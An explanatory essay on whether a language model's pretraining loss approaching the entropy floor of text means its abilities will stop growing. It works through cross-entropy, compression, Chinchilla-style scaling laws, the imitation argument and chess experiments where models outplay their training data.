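# Whether language model loss near its entropy floor implies a capability ceiling

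## What language model loss measures and why it has a floor

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing and code, and they usually score this stage by the loss, the model's average prediction error. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero that no predictor can get below. If today's models are already close to that floor, have their abilities nearly stopped growing too?

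The question became practical in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models and proposed that laboratories use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his own company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal but listed drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The effect of such a limit depends on how loss relates to ability.

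### Scoring a prediction

Software called a tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, the model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, 6.9 for one in a thousand, and infinite for a probability of zero.

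The machine learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Take the first word as given and suppose that a model produces these probabilities for the rest:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
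| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 5.64 |
| Average | | | 2.76 | 3.99 |

The average, 2.76, is the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Raising *e* to the loss in nats gives the perplexity, here about 16, which means the model did as well on average as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at each step. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two carry the same information, and OpenAI can label the loss "log-perplexity" in its chart.

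The model gave the three words together a probability of 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.02, or one in 4,000. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the three losses add up to the logarithm of 4,000.

That total depends less on the tokenizer than the average per token does. Suppose another tokenizer treats "really like" as a single token, and a model that uses it also gives the three words a probability of one in 4,000. The same total is now divided by two tokens instead of three, so the loss is 4.15 nats per token and the perplexity is 63, though the prediction is just as good. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls this dependence on tokenizers and datasets an obvious weakness of perplexity as a common measure. A loss figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which text and tokenizer were used.

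### Why no predictor can beat the entropy

A coin makes the floor easy to see. Let it land heads 90% of the time, with each toss independent of the last. A predictor that knows this and gives heads a probability of 0.9 loses 0.105 nats on each head and 2.303 on each tail, and 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 comes to 0.325 nats per toss. Other predictors do worse:

| Probability given to heads | Average loss in nats | Excess over 0.325 |
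|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 0.80 | 0.362 | 0.037 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.409 | 0.084 |

Underconfidence and overconfidence both raise the average loss. A predictor that gave heads a probability of 1 would incur an infinite loss on the first tail. The coin's entropy is 0.325 nats, which is the average surprise that remains for someone who knows the exact probabilities of heads and tails.

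The general proof takes two lines. Write *p* for the true probabilities of the source and *q* for the model's. The average loss weights each outcome's penalty, −ln *q*, by how often the outcome really occurs. Adding and subtracting the same term splits it in two:

$$L = -\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence from } p \text{ to } q}$$

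The entropy term does not contain *q*, so nothing about the model can change it. The other term, the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), is the extra loss from predicting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It cannot be negative. Since ln *y* is never greater than *y* − 1,

$$-\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) \le 1 - 1 = 0,$$

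and it equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. So the loss is the entropy plus something that is zero at best. The entropy is the floor, and the KL divergence is the reducible loss, the part that a better model could remove.

For text, *p* is the probability of each next token given the tokens before it, and the loss is averaged over positions. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) shows that as training brings the model's probabilities closer to the true ones, the loss at each context length approaches, from above, the conditional entropy of the next token given that much context. The average loss then approaches the data's entropy per token.

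The floor depends on how much context the model can use. Suppose a language has two nouns and two verbs, nouns and verbs alternate, and a fair coin decides which noun or verb comes next. Someone who knows only how common the words are faces four equally likely options, so the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Knowing the previous word as well leaves two options and lowers the entropy to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. More context never raises the entropy and usually lowers it, so a model that can use a whole book has a lower floor than one restricted to the last sentence.

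Loss on real text has both a reducible and an irreducible part. After "37 × 24 =" there is one right continuation. A model that cannot multiply, and spreads its probability evenly over all three-digit numbers, has a loss of 6.8 nats there, which is reducible because a model that can multiply has almost no loss. After "My favorite color is", even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability among several colors, so some loss remains.

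Some of the entropy in text, possibly much of it, need not limit how well a model can do a task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives ceilings on how reliable a model can be. For most tasks, these ceilings come from missing information, because a question leaves something out or the right answer depends on taste. When code has a complete specification, however, the ceiling on producing a program that passes the tests is 100%. The exact tokens are still unpredictable, because many programs satisfy the same specification while differing in variable names, formatting or method. The entropy floor limits how well anyone can predict which of these programs a particular programmer wrote.

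All this assumes that the model has not seen the text. A model that had memorized a test passage could give every token a probability near 1, and its loss on that passage would be close to zero, far below the entropy of the source. The identity would still hold, because it concerns fresh draws from the source, but the loss on that passage would no longer measure prediction. Developers therefore compute the loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data. OpenAI's published figures come from a fixed held-out set drawn from the company's own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR.

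### Loss as the length of a code

The same floor applies to data compression. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of its source. Arithmetic coding, which uses predictions to encode a text as a single number between 0 and 1, can get almost to that limit.

For the chocolate sentence, the encoder starts with the whole interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. "Really" gets a slice 5% wide. The encoder divides that slice in the same way and keeps the 25% that belongs to "like", then divides again and keeps the 2% that belongs to "chocolate". The remaining slice is 1/4,000 of the original interval. Specifying a number inside it takes about 12 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 4,000, plus a small overhead. A receiver with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover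 the words. The losses in the last column of the table above also add up to about 12 bits.

A loss of *L* nats per token corresponds to a code length of about 1.44 × *L* bits per token. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives the exact bound, which is that the expected code length is at most the entropy plus the KL divergence plus 2 bits for the whole text, regardless of its length. The equivalence also holds for training. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out that developers already train language models on the objective they would choose for the best possible compressor. In this sense, Pachocki describes modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

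In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed a megabyte of English news articles published about a year after the release of the models he used, the openly available Qwen3 family. The standard program gzip compressed the text to 3.03 bits per byte. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, also called weights) compressed it to 0.80, and one with 14 billion to 0.60. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, much of which is in words Joyce invented, the larger model only got down to 1.87. Measuring bits per byte instead of per token also removes the tokenizer problem.

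These code lengths exclude the model itself, which the receiver must already have. Greene puts the smallest model's weights at 600 megabytes and estimates that, with the weights included, it would have to compress nearly 3 gigabytes of news before it beat a conventional compressor. The weights don't matter for the question of the floor, because the loss measures how well a finished model predicts new text. A more important limitation is that the 0.60 bits per byte are a sum of entropy and reducible loss, and compressing the news does not separate them. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the 14-billion-parameter model's loss on those articles was close to the entropy floor or well above it.

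### How a scaling law estimates the floor

Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so researchers can't calculate its entropy directly. Instead, they measure how the loss falls as models and datasets grow, fit formulas called scaling laws to the results, and use them to estimate where the loss would level off.

Early scaling laws for language model loss had no floor. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described the loss as a power law, in which multiplying the model's size by a given factor always divides the loss by the same amount. Such a curve approaches zero as models grow, which is impossible for text. Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues added a constant in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They called it the irreducible loss and took it as an estimate of the entropy, with the remaining power law as an estimate of the KL divergence.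 They stated that this interpretation requires the network to be able to match the true distribution exactly, given unlimited data and then unlimited size. If the network cannot learn some regularity at any size, its loss will level off above the entropy. They obtained constants for images, video and mathematics problems, but reported that even the largest language models of the time did not allow a meaningful estimate for language.

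The form in common use since then comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The term with *N* is the extra loss from finite model size, because even a perfectly trained network with *N* parameters predicts less well than the ideal predictor. The term with *D* is the extra loss from training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps. *E* is the loss that would remain if *N* and *D* were both infinite, and Hoffmann and colleagues write that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text.

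They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used an optimization program to search for the values of *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β that brought the formula closest to the observed losses. *E* is therefore a fitted constant, extrapolated from finite models to an infinite one, rather than a measured value.

An extrapolated floor can be wrong even when the curve fits the data well. Let *x* stand for scale and compare two loss curves, 1.7 + 1.0/*x*^0.15 and 1.5 + 1.2/*x*^0.117. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 100 they are never more than a hundredth of a nat apart, so ordinary measurement noise would make them indistinguishable. Yet the first levels off at 1.7 and the second at 1.5. At *x* = 100, where both give a loss of 2.2, the first is 0.5 nats above its floor and the second is 0.7.

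A fitted constant can also appear where no floor is expected. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied networks that learn to reconstruct their own input. A large enough network of this kind can do so perfectly, so the error should be able to reach zero, but the curves fit the results substantially worse without a constant. The paper tentatively suggests that part of the input resembles pure noise, on which the error falls extremely slowly as the network grows. Over the range of sizes that anyone can train, such a slow decline looks much like a constant. If language models learn some patterns in text that slowly, a fitted *E* would include loss that could still be reduced, and the estimated floor would be too high.

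*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the formula as easy to interpret and useful for planning training runs, but finds that it often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. Majumdar's derivation keeps the entropy term but replaces the sum of the two penalties with the larger one. A fitted constant therefore depends on the range of the data and the choice of formula, whereas the entropy floor depends only on the text and the available context, although writers often use one name for both.

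### Where loss comes in the making of a model

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first stage of training. The network starts with random weights. A training program computes the network's loss on a batch of text, adjusts the weights so that the actual text becomes slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives but has not been trained to follow instructions.

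To turn the base model into a product, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In this stage the model attempts a task, often writing out a long chain of intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A checker scores each attempt, which can mean running a test suite on code or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. Training then makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely. Kaplan lists solving science problems, writing code and being helpful and honest assistants among the things models learn in this stage. Raschka, by contrast, says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training gives the model access to it.

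Reinforcement learning raises the average score of the model's attempts and gives it no reference text to match, so the entropy of human writing is not part of what it optimizes. It also shifts the model's probabilities away from the frequencies of ordinary text and toward whatever scores well, so loss on held-out text could rise while the model gets better at its tasks. For this reason, "loss" normally means the base model's loss. Kaplan stresses that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, and Mowshowitz concludes that it misses at least half the picture.

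People who accept these definitions still disagree about what a loss near its floor implies. Some expect ability to reach a ceiling as loss flattens out, because each further multiplication of computing power produces a smaller drop in loss. Others hold that most of the ability comes from the last small reductions in loss. Henighan and colleagues suggested this in 2020, after finding that image models whose loss had almost leveled off still got better at recognizing what was in a picture as they grew larger. A third view is that reinforcement learning makes the pretraining bound irrelevant. Its supporters can cite Ivanov, who estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that models with equally good base models still gain ability over time at about half the pace of the best open models. The disagreement is over where the floor lies, what the laboratories' loss records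 show, how a given drop in loss translates into performance on tasks, and whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacked.

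## The case that a loss near its floor means progress is ending

People who expect progress to end as loss flattens out give two reasons. First, each further cut in loss takes far more computing power than the last, so developers may run out of money, energy or data before their models get much better. Second, even if a developer could pay to remove the last fraction of a nat, the result would seem to be only a perfect imitation of human writers, because a model that predicts human text perfectly reproduces human text.

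### What each further cut in loss costs

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 shows how the price rises. It is usually known as the Chinchilla formula, after the model they trained to test it:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The numbers below illustrate a pattern and do not forecast the loss of current models, because the fit describes one way of training on one collection of text, and later researchers have questioned the constant 1.69. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. In each later row, both are ten times as large as in the row above. Training computation grows roughly with their product, so each row takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one before it.

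| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Loss | Drop from row above | Left above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | | 0.247 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.814 | 0.123 | 0.124 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.752 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.722 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation lowers the perplexity by about half as much as the previous one. A million times the computation lowers it from 6.9 to 5.6, and an infinite amount would only lower it to 5.4.

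In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) compare this kind of scaling with scaling in computer simulation. They treat the loss as an error that falls as a power of the resources used. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, the exponent is 1/2, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times the resources. Scientists already find that hard to manage. For language models, Coveney and Succi take the exponents from the 2020 scaling laws, all below 0.1, and generously round them up to 0.1. The same reduction then takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. With the 2020 exponent for computation alone, 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times the computation.

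They also suggest why the exponents are so small. A network learns by turning simple inputs into outputs with fat tails, in which extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve. Estimates of fat-tailed quantities converge very slowly as data accumulate. Larger datasets also contain more accidental correlations. Coveney and Succi call the fat tails a likely candidate for the cause, so this part of the case is a conjecture.

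Coveney and Succi think scaling still brings improvement, because the exponents are positive, or "wall-free, for now", but they consider them "simply too small to be sustainable beyond the present". Their example is GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that relied on size instead of training in reasoning. It cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as its predecessor, but Coveney and Succi saw no substantial gain in mathematics or science.

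The philosopher Toby Ord did a similar calculation in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. In the 2020 charts, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much computation. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the computation needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had already achieved one such halving, that a second would multiply the computation by another million, and that at a third "probably it's game over".

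His essay concludes only that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", which is a weaker claim than a capability ceiling. He notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computation as the model before, and that in any other field people would expect a visible improvement from such an increase. But he thinks the practical and financial value of a model may rise much faster than its loss falls, in which case developers could rationally keep paying.

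The factors of a million and 10²⁰ come from counting the whole loss as error. If the floor is 1.69, no predictor can halve a loss of 1.94 to 0.97. The reducible loss is a fairer measure of error, and in the table a hundredfold increase in computation halves it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a factor of roughly 90. At that rate, cutting the reducible loss to a tenth would take about three million times the computation, which is a large increase but far less than 10²⁰. Any curve that approaches a floor above zero has to fall more slowly than a power law, so the slower fall that Ord points out in the Chinchilla paper is not necessarily a sign of even worse scaling, as he takes it to be.

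Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply to this objection in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They add a constant, which they call a pedestal, to the formula and let the rest of the loss fall with an exponent of 1/3. As resources grow, the constant makes up more of the total and the slope flattens. If the constant is a tenth of the loss at the smallest scale, it makes up most of the loss once resources exceed about 700 times that scale. If it is a hundredth, the threshold is about a million times. Large models are well past both points. Their total loss therefore falls with a tiny exponent even if a floor exists, and Succi and colleagues conclude that scaling is still unsustainable.

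The algebra is right, but a tiny exponent for the total loss is not evidence that a model predicts badly. A perfect predictor would have an exponent of zero, since it could not improve. In the table, the exponent falls from 0.014 between the first two rows to 0.004 between the last two.

Succi and colleagues also draw on a theory by Sharma and Kaplan in which the exponent is about 4/*d*, where *d* is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. They put *d* near 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04. However, they introduce 4/*d* as a lower bound, so the actual exponent could be higher. The derivation also concerns an error that shrinks to zero, so its counterpart in language modeling is the reducible loss, for which measured exponents are much larger than 0.04. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) reports a reanalysis of the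 Chinchilla results that found exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With those values, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the computation instead of 90.

### Whether spending more stops mattering

Diminishing returns could also end progress by making an enormous budget barely better than a small one. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, model this as a race. One developer always has $1,000 to train a model. The other starts with $1,000 and multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each unit of computation worth 2.8 times as much. The loss follows a version of the Chinchilla formula in terms of computation *C*:

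$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

With these values, the richer developer's lead peaks at about 0.20 nats after a little over three years. After ten years the lead has fallen to 0.09 nats, although the richer developer's budget has reached $340 million. After 20 years it is 0.01 nats, and the budget has passed $100 trillion, more than anyone could spend. The lead shrinks because both models' losses approach the same floor, which leaves the leading model less room to improve.

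Gundlach and colleagues infer from this that models' abilities will converge as well. They write that models are approaching a fixed distribution of human text and that there are "only so many abilities necessary to predict human text". As models grow, the abilities they gain are rarer and narrower. Benchmark evidence from 2025 was mixed. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the best model overall was losing its lead over the best model in a fixed, low price range. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by parameter count instead, the lead seemed constant or growing.

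Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson narrow their earlier conclusion in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, written with two coauthors. The paper proves that the two developers' scores must converge if the measure of performance never falls as computation grows and has an upper limit. The proof does not depend on any facts about language or learning, so convergence in loss is no evidence that abilities converge unless ability also has an upper limit.

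When a measure has no upper limit, the gap between two developers closes, under mild conditions, if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, and persists otherwise. If one developer's computation grows as *aᵗ* and the other's as *bᵗ*, their logarithms stay in a fixed ratio, so the logarithms of those logarithms stay a fixed distance apart.

The length of task that a model can complete is one such measure. Suppose that a task has *n* independent steps and that the model fails at each with probability ε. It completes the whole task half the time when *n* is about 0.69/ε:

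| Error per step | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 693 steps |

Halving the error per step doubles the length of the task a model can complete. If that error fell in proportion to the reducible loss, each row of the Chinchilla table would halve the error and double the task length, and task length would have no ceiling. This assumption is crude, because real steps are not independent and many mispredicted tokens do no harm. Still, it shows that a flattening loss curve is compatible with steady exponential growth in something people care about. Fogelson and colleagues note that the measured length of tasks that models complete half the time has been rising exponentially.

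A chess engine's strength can be measured against humans or against other engines. A program on a cheap phone beats every human, so a stronger engine has almost nothing left to gain against human opponents. Engines can still get stronger relative to one another, so someone who wants to beat the best rival engine still has a reason to buy more computers.

Benchmark scores, like win rates, can't exceed 100%, so they have to flatten near the top. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to MMLU-Pro scores that levels off near 95%, with each further tenfold increase in computation adding only one or two percentage points. But going from 90% to 92% removes a fifth of the errors.

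### The imitation argument

Ability could have an upper limit if predicting human text requires only a limited set of abilities. The imitation argument gives a reason to think so. At the floor, a model's probabilities equal the true ones. If it writes by sampling each token from those probabilities, it produces every continuation exactly as often as people do after the same opening. If 30% of the solutions people write after a problem are correct, 30% of the model's will be too.

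*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this claim for a model trained on answers from several experts, where each answer comes from an expert chosen at random. The model with the lowest possible loss assigns each answer the average of the experts' probabilities for it, so its expected score is the average of their scores and can't exceed the best expert's. If three experts get 40%, 50% and 60% of the questions right, the model is expected to get 50%. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. If people write mostly about what they know, the better-informed experts get more weight on each question, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model might then outscore every expert.

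The proof covers a model exactly at the floor. The argument applies to real models only if a model near the floor behaves almost like one at the floor. Two standard results from information theory show how near it would have to be.

The chain rule for KL divergence gives the gap for a whole text. Let *P* be the true distribution over texts of *n* tokens and *Q* the model's. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

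The gaps at individual tokens add up, so an average gap of 0.2 nats per token comes to 200 nats over 1,000 tokens (a page or two of text).

Pinsker's inequality turns that total into a limit on how differently the model and the human writers can behave. For any set *A* of texts, such as all the correct proofs of a theorem,

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

If the right-hand side were 0.1, the model's chance of writing a correct proof could differ from the human writers' by at most ten percentage points. But two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a limit of 1 or above carries no information. For texts of 1,000 tokens the inequality gives:

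| Gap per token in nats | Gap for the whole text | Largest possible difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 10 (no information) |
| 0.02 | 20 | 3.2 (no information) |
| 0.002 | 2 | 1 (no information) |
| 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

So Pinsker's inequality rules something out only when the gap is below 0.002 nats per token. Under the Chinchilla formula, the gap would still be slightly above that after computation increased by a factor of 10¹⁴. Longer texts need a smaller gap. A sharper result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, always gives a limit below 1, but at 200 nats that limit is within 10⁻⁸⁶ of 1.

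Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar figure by a different method. They calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% reliability, which of two models predicts it better. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. A difference of 0.2 nats requires 13 tokens, and the 0.09 nats that remain after ten years of their race require about 30, or one or two sentences. The number grows as the models converge, as they emphasize, but models now write texts of many thousands of tokens.

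This shows only that a small gap in loss does not mean a model's abilities match those of the people it learned from. It does not show that a model 0.2 nats from the floor is better than human writers. The whole gap could be in spelling and punctuation, or the model could be much worse than those writers.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Reproducing the distribution of human text exactly can require abilities that its writers lack, which also weakens the imitation argument for a model at the entropy floor. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, Not Imitators* that training on human text can make a model smarter than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. The writer only had to choose the primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to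 factor it, which may be far beyond the writer's ability. The product determines its factors, so the entropy of those tokens is almost zero, and a model at the floor would predict them.

The same happens in any text where the answer follows the question but the writer found the answer some other way. In a scientific paper, for example, the results follow the description of the experiment. The writer learned the results by running the experiment, but a model has to infer what it can about them from the description. The pseudonymous writer janus, quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, concludes that the most capable author in a dataset does not set the limit on what a model can learn from it.

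Several commenters thought that this proves too little. One objected that the minimum of a loss function is hardly any guide to what a network of practical size will learn, and that a model that can't factor large numbers incurs very little extra loss on ordinary text. Another replied that what matters is whether training still rewards better inference once a model has reached human level, and that on text like this it does. A third explained the AI researcher Yann LeCun's objection that a model writing at length reads its own output, so each mistake takes it further from the human text it learned to predict. In a chess commentary, for example, it may write that a queen was captured when it wasn't, and then continue as if that were true.

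Despite these objections, Yudkowsky's argument still shows that the training target has no cap at human level, but it doesn't establish how capable any real model will become.

Human prediction gives some evidence about the cap. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages of web text and guess each next token. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%.

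Models learn to assign a probability to every possible next token rather than to guess one, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so they showed 54 people two candidates at a time and asked how likely each was to be the real one. From the answers, they estimated the probability that people give to the correct token. People again did worse than fairly small models such as GPT-2-large.

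One weakness of the comparison is that participants had not studied how the tokenizer splits words. When the researchers counted only tokens that are whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than any person has, and that a good predictor can still be a poor planner. But these weaknesses do not support the imitation argument. Small models passed people at prediction while they were still well below them at answering questions and writing code, and later models improved at both tasks.

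### Chess models that outplay their training data

Zhang and colleagues tested their own proof on chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate 50-million-parameter models on games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained only the written moves and the result of each game, and the models learned by predicting the next character. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

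The result depended on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it samples a move. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, which is the case the proof covers. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data.

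Picking the most probable move works like taking a vote among the players. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in some position and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve blunders. A model that imitates the players perfectly plays the right move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most popular move plays it every time, because each blunder gets only 5%.

The gains came mostly from a small number of positions like this. Across the weakest model's games, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions it rose by more than five points. At the lower temperature, the model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

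The vote fails when most players make the same mistake. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on them, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in its training games. They argue that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that more than random errors separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. They describe the effect as removing noise and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

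The experiment bears on the question of the floor mainly because the network stays the same throughout. Its sharpened probabilities would have a very high loss as predictions of human moves, because they give almost no chance to the many moves that people actually play. Yet the network plays better with them. The best predictor of human moves and the best player are therefore different systems, even when both use the same weights.

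### How much of the argument is left

Imitation still limits the average answer of a base model that samples from its own probabilities, on questions where the writers worked in the same order as the model. Developers can improve on that average by opening the prompt with the kind of text experts write, taking the most probable answer, or generating many answers and keeping one that passes a check. They can also train the model on rewards, which means imitation is no longer the goal.

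The argument about computation is stronger. If the Chinchilla fit is roughly right, each halving of the reducible loss takes 50 to 90 times as much computation. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, describes this as a growing burden that gains in hardware, algorithms and systems have to keep offsetting. In his essay, Ord quotes estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the computation used for leading models grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the amount needed to a third each year, a combined gain of 12 times a year. At that pace, a 90-fold gain takes less than two years. With better algorithms alone, it would take about four.

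Ord objects that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed for each step by a constant factor and leave the exponent unchanged. Fogelson and colleagues cite research finding instead that much of the progress in algorithms makes loss fall faster with scale. In either case, an end to growth in computing budgets would slow the decline in loss well before the floor stopped it. Developers would then miss out on a further reduction of a few hundredths of a nat per token, and the argument that progress is ending holds only if that reduction would add little ability.

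## The case that the last fractions of loss carry most of the ability

Loss can flatten while ability keeps growing if a model learns the easy regularities of text first and the hard ones last. Spelling and common phrases affect nearly every sentence, so learning them removes a lot of loss. Following an argument or recalling an obscure fact helps predict only a few tokens, so learning to do either barely lowers the average loss. If this is right, a developer who lowers loss by the last few hundredths of a nat gains much more ability than one would expect from such a small drop.

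### What a model learns first

The best-known statement of this view comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which he wrote after the release of GPT-3. He describes training as a passage through levels of language and attaches rough figures to them, in bits per character:

| Loss in bits per character | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it guesses characters at random |
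| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces come |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, plurals, punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough consistency to sound human for a few sentences |

These figures illustrate Gwern's argument that "the last bits are deepest" and do not come from a single training run. A model removes the first three bits of loss with very little training, because every character in the training data carries information about letter frequencies. Later gains are smaller and take longer. By the end, any reader would notice the remaining errors, such as someone who dies and then speaks ten sentences later, but each kind is so rare that it adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

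His example is a sentence in which a woman named Janelle "ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned how names relate to pronouns gives "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning the rule lowers the loss on it by 0.014 bits per character. If such a choice came up once every thousand characters, learning the rule would lower the average loss over a whole text by 0.001 bits per character.

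Henighan and colleagues saw a similar progression within single questions. They asked GPT-3 family models, from very small to very large, what 6 times 4 is. The smallest models put some probability on small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones favored multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 a high probability. Asked who the second president of the United States was, middle-sized models answered George Washington. They had learned that the question called for a president but not that "second" mattered. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew, even though the kinds of mistakes changed.

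*Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, making this argument with the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. To predict it, a model has to work out who did it from the clues, the characters and their motives. Suppose there are eight suspects and the novel is 100,000 tokens long. A model that divides its probability evenly among the suspects has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, on the name. Solving the mystery would lower its average loss over the book by about 0.00002 nats per token.

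The example also shows a weakness in the argument. A model could predict the culprit's name fairly well without following the plot, by learning that the culprit is rarely the first suspect. Predicting the name perfectly in every novel would require solving the mystery, but most of the available reduction in loss may come from such shortcuts.

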